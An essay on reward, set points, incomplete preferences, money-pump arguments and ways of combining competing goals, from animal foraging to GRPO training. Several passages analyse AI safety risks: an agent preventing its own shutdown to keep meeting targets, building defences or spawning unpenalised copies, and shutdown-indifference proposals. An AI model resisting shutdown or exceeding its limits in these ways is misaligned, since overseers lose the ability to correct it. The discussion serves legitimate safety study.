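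Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal can't wait for digestion before it learns, so it estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce its drive, and saccharin misleads it. In 1969 David McFarland let thirsty animals peck a key that delivered water either to the mouth or straight to the stomach. Both routes quenched thirst equally well, but the animals learned to use the key only when the water went to the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin's account also explains this awkward finding well, because it implies that an animal that doesn't taste the water expects no benefit from pecking.

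The reply is weaker for the well-fed rats. An animal near its set point that mistakes saccharin for sugar should expect to overshoot, so it should find saccharin less attractive than a hungry animal does, and perhaps unpleasant.

People also eat when they are full. To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus *T* to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the animal's needs. Suppose each portion carries a bonus of 4. At its set point, the forager earns −1 + 4 = 3 for one extra portion and −3 + 4 = 1 for a second, but a third would earn −5 + 4 = −1. It therefore eats two portions too many, as if the bonus had raised its set point by 2.

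The forager's weight stays within limits, but its total reward no longer does, even though the theory began with set points. Each time the forager burns off a portion and eats another, the changes in drive cancel and the bonus of 4 remains, so without discounting the total grows for as long as the forager lives. The bonus also requires an exchange rate between the pleasure of eating and the discomfort of being overfed.

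Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone, rather than a set point, drives some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert or lingering at a party. They also admit that a set point for wealth seems odd, since rich people often want to be richer. They suggest that people may still work towards limited targets, and report that taxi drivers tend to go home after earning a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. But a daily target limits only a day's work, so someone who stops at the same sum every evening may still want as much money as possible by the end of the year.

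Keramati and Gutkin assume that physiological stability is the basic goal and derive reward from it, whereas Klopf made stability a subgoal of pleasure. His theory can explain the appeal of saccharin, because in it sensory nerves excite the brain's control centre directly, so a taste can please an animal without meeting any need. It also explains curiosity, because repeated stimuli lose their effect on the nervous system and an animal that wants excitation has to look for new ones. Keramati and Gutkin describe novelty and social rewards as a key challenge for their theory, because no known set point corresponds to them.

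Klopf's theory explains these cases partly because anything an animal pursues can count as a source of excitation. Drive reduction makes riskier predictions, such as the falling value of very large meals. Like Klopf, Keramati and Gutkin don't treat survival as the final purpose of behaviour. They note that stability may serve reproduction, as when parents sacrifice themselves for their young.

### Bounded goals for artificial agents

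Roland Pihlakas, who helped to develop the soft maximin rules described earlier, argues that artificial agents would be safer with set points. An agent designed to make as many paperclips as possible always has a reason to make more, whereas one with a target of a hundred has a reason to stop. If the second agent also has targets for energy use and disturbance to its surroundings, pursuing one target too far makes it miss the others. Pihlakas proposes penalising the squared distance from each target, so that large misses count disproportionately. He expects such agents to stop acting once they have met their targets, and to resist correction less because less is at stake.

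He considers a set point stricter than asking an agent not to try too hard, since the agent must actively avoid having too much. He doesn't think every goal has a set point, and he proposes diminishing returns for money and other resources.

However, limiting an agent's goal does not limit the effort it puts into reaching it. An agent that wants exactly a hundred paperclips in a box can never be certain that they are all there. It could keep counting them, or build a fortress around the box to raise the probability from 99.99% to 99.9999%. Penalising effort might not help, because the agent could easily create a copy of itself without that penalty and leave the work to the copy.

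Pihlakas answers that creating such a copy has drawbacks for the agent, because the agent remains responsible for what the copy does and a fortress would disturb the agent's other targets. This answer depends on the designer having included a target for everything the fortress might damage, with enough weight to affect the agent's choices. He also regards set points as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

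The features that let drive reduction avoid Hull's difficulties make this problem worse. Hull's animal acts when it is hungry, but Keramati and Gutkin's agent minimises drive over its whole future, so it acts before a deficit arises. It will rest at its set point only if it foresees no threat to that state. It may hoard if it expects a shortage, and if it expects to miss its targets after someone switches it off, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown.

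Squared penalties can also give an agent strong incentives when it is far from a target. An agent that is 100 units from one target reduces its penalty by 199 if it moves one unit closer, since 100² − 99² = 199. With equal weights, it would accept moving 14 units away from another target that it had been meeting exactly, which adds a penalty of 196. The agent's score has a maximum of zero but no minimum, and Pihlakas recognises that someone could manipulate the agent by pushing one of its variables far out of range. He also warns that badly chosen targets could cause harm, and that agents without such limits might gain power over those that have them. When he and his colleagues tested language models with targets of this kind, the models sometimes drifted into maximising.

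## Does rationality demand a complete ranking?

Suppose again that the forager values a portion of water at somewhere between 1.2 and 2 portions of food, so it can't rank two portions of water against three of food. The main argument for calling this gap irrational is that the forager could accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. If the argument works, every rational agent satisfies the completeness axiom.

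Gustafsson (2022) introduces the idea in *Money-Pump Arguments* with an example of preferences that run in a circle. A newly hired academic in 1955 prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But the academic also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays so much more. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

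### A loss without a bad trade

The forager's preferences aren't circular, so the pump has to work differently. The forager prefers 3.25 portions of food (A+) to three portions (A), but can't rank either against two portions of water (B). It starts with A+, swaps it for B, then swaps B for A, and has lost a quarter of a portion of food.

Neither swap goes against a preference. But making both is irrational, because the forager ends up with A when it could have kept A+, and it knew this beforehand. An agent indifferent between A+ and B would avoid this loss, since it would prefer B to A and refuse the second swap.

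The argument assumes that the forager knew about both offers from the start. If the second offer came as a surprise, the loss might be bad luck. The argument also assumes that when the forager prefers neither of two options, it may take either. Finally, it assumes what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. Once the forager has given up A+, having held it is a sunk cost and should not affect what the forager chooses next.

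Even with these assumptions, the pump is unreliable. The forager may keep the water, in which case it has lost nothing and the exploiter has only traded water for food. Gustafsson accepts this and looks for a pump that forces the loss.

### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson first asks which of the two swaps was the mistake. If the forager's preferences are rational but the sequence of choices is not, at least one choice in it must be irrational. By separability, the second swap was not the mistake, because A+ was already out of reach, so the first was. Whether the first swap was rational can't depend on what the forager does later, so it was irrational even if the forager goes on to keep the water. Gustafsson concludes that, as a precaution, an agent shouldn't give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with a worse version of that option and can't leave it with anything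 it prefers to that option.

This precaution protects the forager from the simple pump, but Gustafsson designs another pump that exploits it. In a desert version, at each step the forager can either take what is on offer, which ends the evening, or go on to the next.

| Step | On offer | If the forager refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 portions of food | Step 2 |
| 2 | 2.75 portions of food | Step 3 |
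| 3 | 2 portions of water | Step 4 |
| 4 | 3.25 portions of food or 1.9 of water | It must take one of them |

The forager can't rank any of these amounts of food against either amount of water. It reasons backwards from step 4, where it might take either option. At step 3, going on might leave it with 1.9 portions of water instead of 2, and can't get it anything it prefers to 2, so under precaution it takes the 2. At step 2, it therefore chooses between 2.75 portions of food and 2 of water, and might take either. At step 1, refusing might leave it with 2.75 portions of food instead of 3, and can't get it anything it prefers to 3. It therefore takes the 3 portions, although it could have refused every offer and eaten 3.25.

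This is the strongest version of the argument, since the exploiter can now count on the result. But the forager loses only because it treats its own later choices as outside its control. It avoids step 4 in case it then takes 1.9 portions of water after refusing 2, though nothing would make it do that. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will break ties in a harmless way. He replies that this certainty doesn't make the harmful choice irrational unless separability is false, so the argument depends heavily on separability.

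### A rule with a memory

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) rejects that assumption and proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. If the forager swaps 3.25 portions of food for the water, it can't then swap the water for 3 portions. It could accept 3.5 portions, because that is better than what it gave up.

The policy also makes the longer series of offers harmless. After refusing 3 portions of food, the forager can't take 2.75, and after refusing 2 portions of water, it can't take 1.9. So if it refuses the first offer, it will end up with either 2 portions of water or 3.25 of food. Neither is worse than 3 portions of food, so the forager has no reason to settle for 3.

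Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the forager has given up 3.25 portions of food for a choice between 3 portions and 2.5. The policy forbids both, so the forager would have to break it or take neither. But a forager that foresaw this choice would have kept the 3.25 portions, because it likes both alternatives less.

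Gustafsson objects that the policy honours a sunk cost. Two foragers with the same preferences can be at the same spring with the same offer of 3 portions of food, yet the policy lets only one accept, because the other once had 3.25. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a response to Gustafsson's case against circular preferences, asks why an agent should choose as if it had no memory. People usually go wrong with sunk costs by giving up something they would prefer, such as an evening at home, to justify money they have already spent. Thornley's policy doesn't make the forager give up anything it would prefer, since it only decides between options that the forager's preferences leave open.

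Gustafsson and Thornley disagree partly about what the argument is for. Gustafsson wants to know what rationality requires. If an agent may follow the policy but doesn't have to, he can still object that the agent could make an irrational series of choices without any single choice being irrational. Thornley wants to know whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, and for that question it matters more that they could follow the policy and would lose nothing by doing so.

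Thornley's title refers to a common claim in writing on AI safety, that theorems show any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems people cite and found that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes completeness.

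Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result about a similar rule. At each point the agent discards any available plan that it likes less than another available plan. It also discards any plan that it liked less than another at an earlier point, even if that other plan is no longer available. Petersen proves that such an agent never foreseeably accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, including when chance affects the outcome. The agent's preferences needn't be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. But the proofs for uncertain outcomes assume that preferences stay the same, so they don't cover an agent whose goals change.

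### Parts that can veto

Thornley's forager may swap food for water even though it can't rank them. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, instead interprets a gap in an agent's ranking as a reason for it to keep what it has. He imagines an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would swap either for a pizza with both toppings. It behaves like a committee that must agree unanimously, where one member cares about pepperoni and the other about mushrooms.

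Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind, if it has enough members, can represent any preferences without circles over a finite set of options. The forager's committee could have one member that values water at 1.2 and another that values it at 2. If the forager has 3.25 portions of food, the first member vetoes a swap for two portions of water, which are worth only 2.4 to it, so the simple money pump never starts. Wentworth's real-world example is a financial market. He says it is hard to exploit, even though no single utility function describes it because its behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among the traders.

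The committee model is less helpful when the agent has nothing to keep. Suppose a hungry and thirsty forager is halfway between the seeds and the spring, with neither food nor water. Both committee members would approve either trip rather than none, so requiring unanimity doesn't determine where the forager goes.

### A contract between the parts

Wentworth later changed his mind, after Nate Soares persuaded him that the members would want to give up some of their vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates the argument with two friends who share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom, even though those two swaps would have brought them pepperoni, which both prefer. If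 each agrees to give up that veto, they act on a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

The contract has to take account of how often each offer comes up, or one member of the committee may lose by it. Suppose that over a long season the forager gets 40 chances to swap three portions of food for two of water and, on other evenings, 80 chances to swap two portions of water for 3.25 of food. With both vetoes in force, it refuses all 120 offers. Suppose instead that it accepts every offer of water and tosses a coin over each offer of food. On average it gives up 120 portions of food for 80 of water, and 80 of water for 130 of food, so it ends the season with ten more portions of food and no less water. Both members approve. Wentworth and Lorell draw lots once, when the members sign the contract, but the averages are the same.

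A forager that follows this contract acts as if two portions of water were worth exactly 3.25 of food, an exchange rate of 1.625. If the numbers of offers were reversed, it could make the same gain by accepting every offer of food and tossing a coin to decide whether to accept each offer of water. It would then act as if the rate were 1.5. The contract produces a common scale, but the rate depends partly on which offers the forager meets.

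Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several weak points. The members may disagree about how often each offer will come up, and then no contract may suit them both. They also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A forager that saw both swaps coming could trade 3 portions of food for water and then the water for 3.25 portions of food without any contract. Petersen's rule would require it to end up with something at least that hard to beat. In cases like this, the forager has to look ahead but doesn't need a complete ranking.

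### Acting as if there were an exchange rate

Looking ahead doesn't fully answer the contracting argument, because the history-dependent rule itself can push a forager that stores what it gains towards a single exchange rate. Suppose the forager cares only about its totals and knows that it can choose 3.9 portions of food or 2 of water on Monday, and 2.5 of food or 2 of water on Tuesday.

| Monday, Tuesday | Total | Value if water counts 1.2 | Value if water counts 2 |
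|---|---|---|---|
| Food, food | 6.4 food | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Food, water | 3.9 food, 2 water | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Water, food | 2.5 food, 2 water | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Water, water | 4 water | 4.8 | 8 |

The forager can't rank Tuesday's two options in isolation. But if it takes water on Monday and food on Tuesday, it ends up with less food and no more water than if it had taken food on Monday and water on Tuesday. So if it chooses water on Monday, the rule requires it to choose water on Tuesday too.

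The same reasoning applies to a longer series of evenings that each offer two portions of water or some amount of food. If a plan takes water on one evening and food on another that offers less food, swapping the two choices gives a better plan. The remaining plans take food only when the amount is above some cut-off, just as a forager with a single exchange rate would. The forager may choose among several cut-offs at the start but must then keep to the one it chose.

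Wentworth raised a general form of this objection in the discussion of Petersen's post. In his view, an agent that follows Petersen's rule chooses one of several complete rankings at the start and acts on it from then on. Petersen replies that what an agent chooses is different from what its preferences require. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone the other way.

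The difference can also show up in behaviour when the mule makes a fresh choice, because it might still go to the hay even if the bucket were slightly fuller. Petersen is right that one series of choices doesn't reveal a complete ranking, though within a series, as Wentworth rightly argues, an agent with gaps in its ranking may be hard to tell apart from one without them.

Petersen also proves limits on how far the rule can close gaps when options appear that the agent didn't foresee. If the options fall into classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. A forager that could never rank food against water would have two such classes. The forager with rates between 1.2 and 2 doesn't fit this pattern, because it ranks 4.5 portions of food above both 3 portions of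 food and 2 of water but can't rank the 3 portions of food against the 2 of water. This guarantee therefore doesn't cover the moderate gaps in Raz's and Chang's examples. However, another of Petersen's results does keep a choice open between unranked options if the agent has met nothing better than either.

The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal to design AI systems with no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that they have no reason to interfere with the off switch. Wentworth worries that such a system might settle on a plan in which the switch stays unpressed, and then prevent anyone from pressing it. Petersen agrees that gaps in preferences aren't enough to keep a system from interfering, but points out that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions.

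### Maximising without a complete ranking

Recent work has mostly weakened the case for completeness. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, find that examples like Raz's needn't make rational choice impossible. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) uses the history-dependent rule to argue that an agent can avoid exploitation without having preferences over every state of the world.

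The 2026 essay also argues that knowing an agent maximises a utility function tells us little about how it will behave, because the function can score actions and histories as well as results. One of its examples is a trading program that earns 1 for doing what a profit-seeking trader would do if that is legal, or for making no trade if it isn't, and 0 for anything else. The program maximises a number that gives no exchange rate between profit and obeying the law. Similarly, if a reward could depend on the options the forager had turned down, someone could write one that reproduces everything the forager does under Thornley's policy. The forager would then have a scalar reward without having a definite view of what water is worth.

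If completeness is optional, money-pump arguments also give less support to the other axioms behind scalar reward. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all depend on completeness. Even with that assumption, Gustafsson finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity.

A heterostat has complete preferences whether or not rationality requires them, because it ranks everything by the variable it maximises. If rationality doesn't require completeness, an agent can be rational without being a heterostat. It can reject any plan it likes less than another and choose freely among the rest, even if none of them is the best. If a designer instead builds a single exchange rate into the forager's reward, consistency gives no reason to choose one rate between 1.2 and 2 over another.

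## What could fix the exchange rate between competing goals?

A designer might look to the goals themselves for a reason to choose one exchange rate over another. Suppose the forager's preferences about food and its preferences about water each satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Its choices between gambles over food alone then yield a utility function for food, and its choices between gambles over water alone yield one for water. It seems natural to add the two functions and choose the option with the highest total.

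But each function is unique only up to a choice of zero and unit. If *u* represents the forager's interest in water, so does 10*u* + 3, because it ranks every gamble over water in the same way. Adding 3 doesn't affect the choice between options, since it raises every option's total by the same amount, but multiplying by 10 makes water count ten times as much against food. Nothing in the forager's interest in water favours *u* over 10*u*, so the sum has no meaning until someone supplies an exchange rate between the two units. The earlier gambles between food and water revealed a rate only because the forager already had preferences between the two goods.

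### Income, love and chess

In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Edmonds (1997) argues that there may be no exchange rate between competing goals. He imagines someone who wants both income and love but can't meaningfully translate amounts of one into amounts of the other. If some actions bring income and others bring love, no action is best, and the person doesn't even behave as if they were maximising a single utility.

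The usual reply is that the person does choose something, and the choice reveals the exchange rate. Edmonds calls this circular. Economists use a utility function to explain and predict choices, but a function inferred from a choice can't explain that same choice. It is useful only if it also predicts what the person will do in other situations. The demand is fair, and a scalar theory can sometimes meet it. In the earlier forager example, three answers fixed the value of every longer history, and any later choice could have contradicted those answers.

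Edmonds's main example is chess. Early in a game nobody can calculate which moves will win, so players go by rough indicators, such as the number of pieces, control of the central squares and the time left on the clock. The trade-off between these indicators changes with the position and the opponent. Edmonds concludes that the trade-off results from the player's decision-making and doesn't represent a motive behind it.

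I think the chess example supports the opposite view. The indicators matter because they affect the chance of winning, so that chance gives them a common scale. An extra pawn is worth more in positions where it improves the player's chances more. Chess therefore shows that a further goal can fix the exchange rate between two competing goals if both serve it. An animal's expected number of descendants may fix such a rate between food and water, which would explain how natural selection came to set the animal's priorities. Income and love are a better example for Edmonds, because a person may want each for its own sake.

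Edmonds also points to behaviour that a single utility function does not easily explain. People sometimes switch back and forth between two courses of action while their surroundings change slowly in one direction. He suggests that they are trying out different models of what they want and finding none satisfactory. But someone with a single utility function could do the same near a break-even point if their estimates of the two options were slightly noisy. Edmonds regards the evidence for and against a single utility as equivocal.

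### Rescaling every goal from 0 to 1

A common fix is to rescale each goal's scores so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose the forager can go to a patch of seeds (X), juicy cactus fruit (Y) or a spring (Z). The food and water scores below come from separate utility functions with arbitrary units.

| Option | Food | Water | Raw sum | Rescaled sum | Rescaled sum if W is available |
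|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, seeds | 10 | 0 | **10** | 1 | 1 |
| Y, cactus fruit | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | **1.1** | 1.3 |
| Z, spring | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1.5** |
| W, poisonous berries | −10 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The seeds have the highest raw total, but only because the food scores are larger numbers. Rescaling divides the food scores by 10 and leaves the water scores unchanged, which gives the cactus fruit the highest total. Suppose the forager then notices some poisonous berries that would make it lose food it has already eaten. It would never choose them, but they double the range of the food scores. The seeds, fruit and spring now score 1, 0.8 and 0.5 for food, and the spring has the highest total.

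The reversal can be understood as a change in the exchange rate. The seeds are best if a unit of water is worth less than 8 units of food, the fruit is best between 8 and 12, and the spring is best above 12. The raw sum sets the rate at 1, rescaling sets it at 10, and the berries raise it to 20, but none of these rates is based on what the forager wants.

A designer could prevent the berries from having this effect by fixing each range in advance, using the best and worst possible outcomes. The method would still assume that the distance from worst to best matters equally for every goal. If the forager slightly preferred smooth sand to rough, the difference between the smoothest and roughest sand would count as much as the difference between safety and capture by the hawk.

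### Arrow's theorem inside one agent

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a similar difficulty affects every way of combining rankings. His subject was voting, but the theorem also applies if goals take the place of voters. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of goals, each of which ranks all the options. Arrow asked for a procedure that meets these conditions:

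- It turns any set of rankings into one complete and transitive ranking.
- If every goal ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how the goals rank those two (the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- No goal is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

No procedure meets all of these conditions. Rescaling, for example, violates the condition about irrelevant alternatives, because including the berries changes how the fruit and the spring rank against each other.

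May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, applied Arrow's framework to a single person's preferences. He argued that people who judge by many criteria will sometimes have circular preferences. Suppose the forager goes wherever most of its goals point:

| Goal | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Seeds | Spring | Burrow |
| Water | Spring | Burrow | Seeds |
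| Safety | Burrow | Seeds | Spring |

The seeds rank above the spring on food and safety, the spring ranks above the burrow on food and water, and the burrow ranks above the seeds on water and safety. The ranking on each goal is consistent, but a forager that follows the majority of its goals has circular preferences, so its choices don't maximise any single quantity.

May thought that this explained circular choices which experimenters had observed. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) re-examined the data from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. The theorem doesn't depend on that evidence, because it concerns which procedures are possible. An agent may use a procedure that avoids circular choices by breaking another condition.

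The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's framework doesn't suit moral values within one person. Voters can change how they rank a given set of options, but a value such as fairness can rank them in only one way. A procedure for weighing values therefore needn't handle every possible set of rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes versions of the theorem that consider only one set of rankings, but they need a different condition. If the goal of getting food favours one option in each of two pairs and the goal of getting water favours the other, the same goal must prevail both times. A forager that puts food first when it is slightly thirsty would then have to do so when it is dying of thirst. This is a good reason to reject the condition and consider the strength of each preference.

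In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen concluded that a procedure for combining people's preferences has to compare their strengths across people, as well as measure them within each person. The same applies to goals. Suppose the seeds beat the spring by 10 on food and lose by 1 on water. Changing the two units can turn these gaps into 1 and 10, or any other pair of positive numbers. If the result must not depend on the units, and no other option may supply a standard, the sizes of the gaps can't affect the result.

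Some economists would drop the independence condition. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls it "an unfortunate idea" to impose the condition on every ethical method of combining preferences. Other options can help an observer judge how strong a preference is. But in the desert example, the berries also change the forager's choice, without changing how much it wants food or water.

Grades can settle conflicts between goals with less information than an exchange rate requires. Suppose food, water and safety each grade every site as excellent, good, poor or terrible, and the forager goes to the site with the highest middle grade. This procedure meets Arrow's conditions when they are applied to grades instead of rankings. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed the approach for elections, insist that voters share a common language of grades. For the forager, "good" would have to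 mark the same level of value for water as for food, but there would be no need to specify how much better good is than poor. However, the middle grade ignores the size of a loss, so a site that is excellent for food, good for water and terrible for safety still counts as good.

### The rabbit and the wolf

Designers of *modular* reinforcement learning systems face the same problem. They give each goal its own module, which learns to estimate the return that would follow from each action, called the action's *Q-value*. An arbitrator then picks the agent's action. Russell and Zimdars's *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003) proposed an arbitrator that adds up the modules' Q-values and picks the action with the highest total. If each module learns from the actions the agent actually takes, rather than those the module would have preferred, the agent ends up with the best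 policy for the sum of the rewards. The designer therefore sets the exchange rate when writing the rewards.

That is inconvenient for programmers who want to reuse one another's modules. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes an impossibility result that Bhat, Isbell and Mateas derived from Arrow's theorem in 2006. The result adds a condition called *scale invariance*, under which multiplying one module's Q-values by a constant should not affect the arbitrator's choice. With three or more actions, no arbitrator can satisfy both this condition and the counterparts of Arrow's conditions. Bhat and colleagues recommended dropping the ban on dictators and appointing a benevolent one.

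Simpkins and Isbell built such an arbitrator and tested it on a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a five-by-five grid. The food module receives 1 for a meal and −0.1 for any other step. The wolf module receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for any other step. The arbitrator uses a separate reward to learn which module to obey in each situation. To imitate a module written by another programmer, they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten. An agent that added the modules' Q-values then settled at a lower score, while the arbitrator did as well as before.

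The rewards show why. Leaving aside steps on which the rabbit meets both food and wolf, the totals are:

| What happens | Sum of module rewards | Sum with wolf module × 10 | Arbitrator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rabbit eats | 1.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The rabbit meets the wolf | −1.1 | −10.1 | 0 |

In the original sum, a meal adds as much reward as a meeting with the wolf subtracts. The same is true of the arbitrator's reward, which differs from the original sum only in its zero and unit. After the change, one meeting with the wolf subtracts as much from the sum as ten meals add. Simpkins and Isbell scored both agents by the arbitrator's reward, and the summing agent did worse because its exchange rate differed from the one in the score.

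Simpkins and Isbell's design makes modules reusable, as intended, but it moves the exchange rate from the modules to the arbitrator, and a programmer still has to write it. They acknowledge this drawback and suggest asking why the rabbit should avoid the wolf or eat at all. Their answer is that it should live long and prosper, which is again a further goal that both modules serve.

### Does a whole inherit its parts' goals?

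These results bear on Klopf's claim that brains and societies are heterostats because their elements are. Suppose two foragers share a small pool. If both sip, each gets 3 portions of water. If one drains the pool while the other sips, the one draining it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both try to drain it, they get 1 each. Each forager gets more by draining, whatever the other does, so two maximisers end up with 2 portions between them instead of 6. The pair doesn't maximise its total even though water gives both foragers a common unit.

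Arrow's theorem implies that the parts' rankings may not determine what the whole should maximise. Klopf distinguished two kinds of heterostat, and both avoid this problem. In an integrated heterostat, all the parts can reach their maxima together, so nobody has to weigh one part's loss against another's gain. In a limited heterostat, the controlling part is a dictator in Arrow's sense, so its ranking determines the whole's. Between these extremes, a whole can be a heterostat only if something sets an exchange rate between its parts and something makes the parts act on that rate, and Klopf identifies neither in his analogy between neurons and people.

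### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The best argument for adding goals together comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He wrote about individuals and society, but goals and an agent can again take their places. The theorem assumes that the agent's overall preferences over gambles, and the ranking of gambles by each goal, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever they rank equally on every goal. Harsanyi proved that the agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the goals' utilities, plus a constant. If the agent also prefers one gamble to another whenever it ranks higher on some goal and lower on none, the weights can all be positive.

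The proof derives a weighted sum without assuming that goals add up. If two gambles have the same expected food utility and the same expected water utility, they are equally good for both goals, so the agent must be indifferent between them. Its overall utility therefore depends only on those two expected values. The axioms also require the utility of a fair coin toss between two options to lie halfway between the utilities of those options. If a function of two numbers always behaves this way, its graph is a flat plane, which is the graph of a weighted sum.

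An agent can reject the condition that it must be indifferent between two options whenever they have the same expected utility for each of its goals. Suppose the food and water utilities both run from 0 to 1. A forager that needs to eat and drink on the same evening will prefer a certain (0.5, 0.5) to a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), although both options have an expected utility of 0.5 for each goal. The theorem is more convincing for goals whose value doesn't depend on each other.

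Even then, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. They come from the agent's overall preferences, which Harsanyi took as given. If the forager is indifferent between the seeds and the spring in the first table, a unit of water has ten times the weight of a unit of food. Another forager with the same interest in food and the same interest in water could give a unit of water twenty times the weight, and both foragers would satisfy every condition of the theorem.

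The seeds, the fruit and the spring are all *Pareto optimal*, meaning the forager can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, an essay on the reward hypothesis, quotes the standard view that all such solutions count as equally good without more information about preferences. The essay accepts that some exact reward function may describe a person who wants both health and a career, but doubts that it is worth looking for, because the function may keep changing and nobody is likely to find the right one.

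### Patient and impatient goals

Weights that seem fair today may not stay fair if the goals have different discount factors. Suppose the forager's discount factor per evening is 0.9 for food and 0.5 for water, and it gives them equal weight tonight. Three evenings ahead, a unit of food has a weight of 0.9³ = 0.729 and a unit of water 0.5³ = 0.125. The forager therefore plans to choose one unit of food over three units of water on that evening, by 0.729 to 0.375. When the evening comes, both weights are 1 again, and it chooses the water.

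Such reversals can leave the forager with the result it likes least. Suppose that each evening it can either gather one unit of food or drink 1.5 units of water, and that it plans over an infinite future.

| Plan | Value on the first evening |
|---|---|
| Drink tonight, then always gather | 1.5 + 9 = 10.5 |
| Always gather | 10 |
| Always drink | 3 |

The forager drinks on the first evening and intends to gather from then on. But on the second evening it makes the same calculation and drinks again. It never gathers food, and so follows the plan it ranked last.

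The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. An agent that uses the same weights every evening, regardless of what happened before, plans for tomorrow with weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5 but, when tomorrow comes, chooses with weights of 1 to 1. The two ratios match only if the discount factors are equal or one of the goals has no weight. Discounting the combined reward by 0.9 would make the forager's plans consistent, but it would override the water goal's own discount factor of 0.5. Under that factor, one unit of water tonight is worth the same as two tomorrow, yet the agent would wait for the two.

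The forager can avoid the reversal if its reward depends on how much time has passed. For example, gathering can earn 1 every evening, while drinking earns 1.5 on the first evening, 0.83 on the second and 0.46 on the third. With a single discount factor of 0.9, these rewards reproduce the weights the forager used on the first evening, so it drinks once and then gathers as planned. The reward is still a scalar, but the forager has to remember when it started.

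Because of that memory, the weights depend on when the forager started. After ten evenings, food, the patient goal, has about 357 times the weight of water and dominates almost completely. A forager that started that evening, in the same place and with the same needs, would still weight the two equally. It is hard to see why the starting date should matter so much. The question of how to compare an agent's goals across time also arises when the goals themselves change.

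### Several rewards for one language model

Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning often have several aims, such as correct answers, the right format and brevity. In a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each question and a program scores each response on each aim. Trainers usually add up a response's scores, subtract the group's average total and divide by the standard deviation of the group's totals, a measure of spread. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

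When rewards are simply added, their units affect how much each one counts. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that the rewards with the largest variance can dominate the total even if the designer gave the others substantial weight. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that normalising the total can also hide how many aims a response met. Suppose two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1 on one question, and 0 and 2 on another. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 on both questions, although the better response to the second question met twice as many aims as the better response to the first.

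Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. The second question now has advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. In tests of software tool use, a small model scored 32.8% for accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Other researchers have used the method to design molecules (*C-MORAL*, 2026) and to answer questions with several searches at once (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026).

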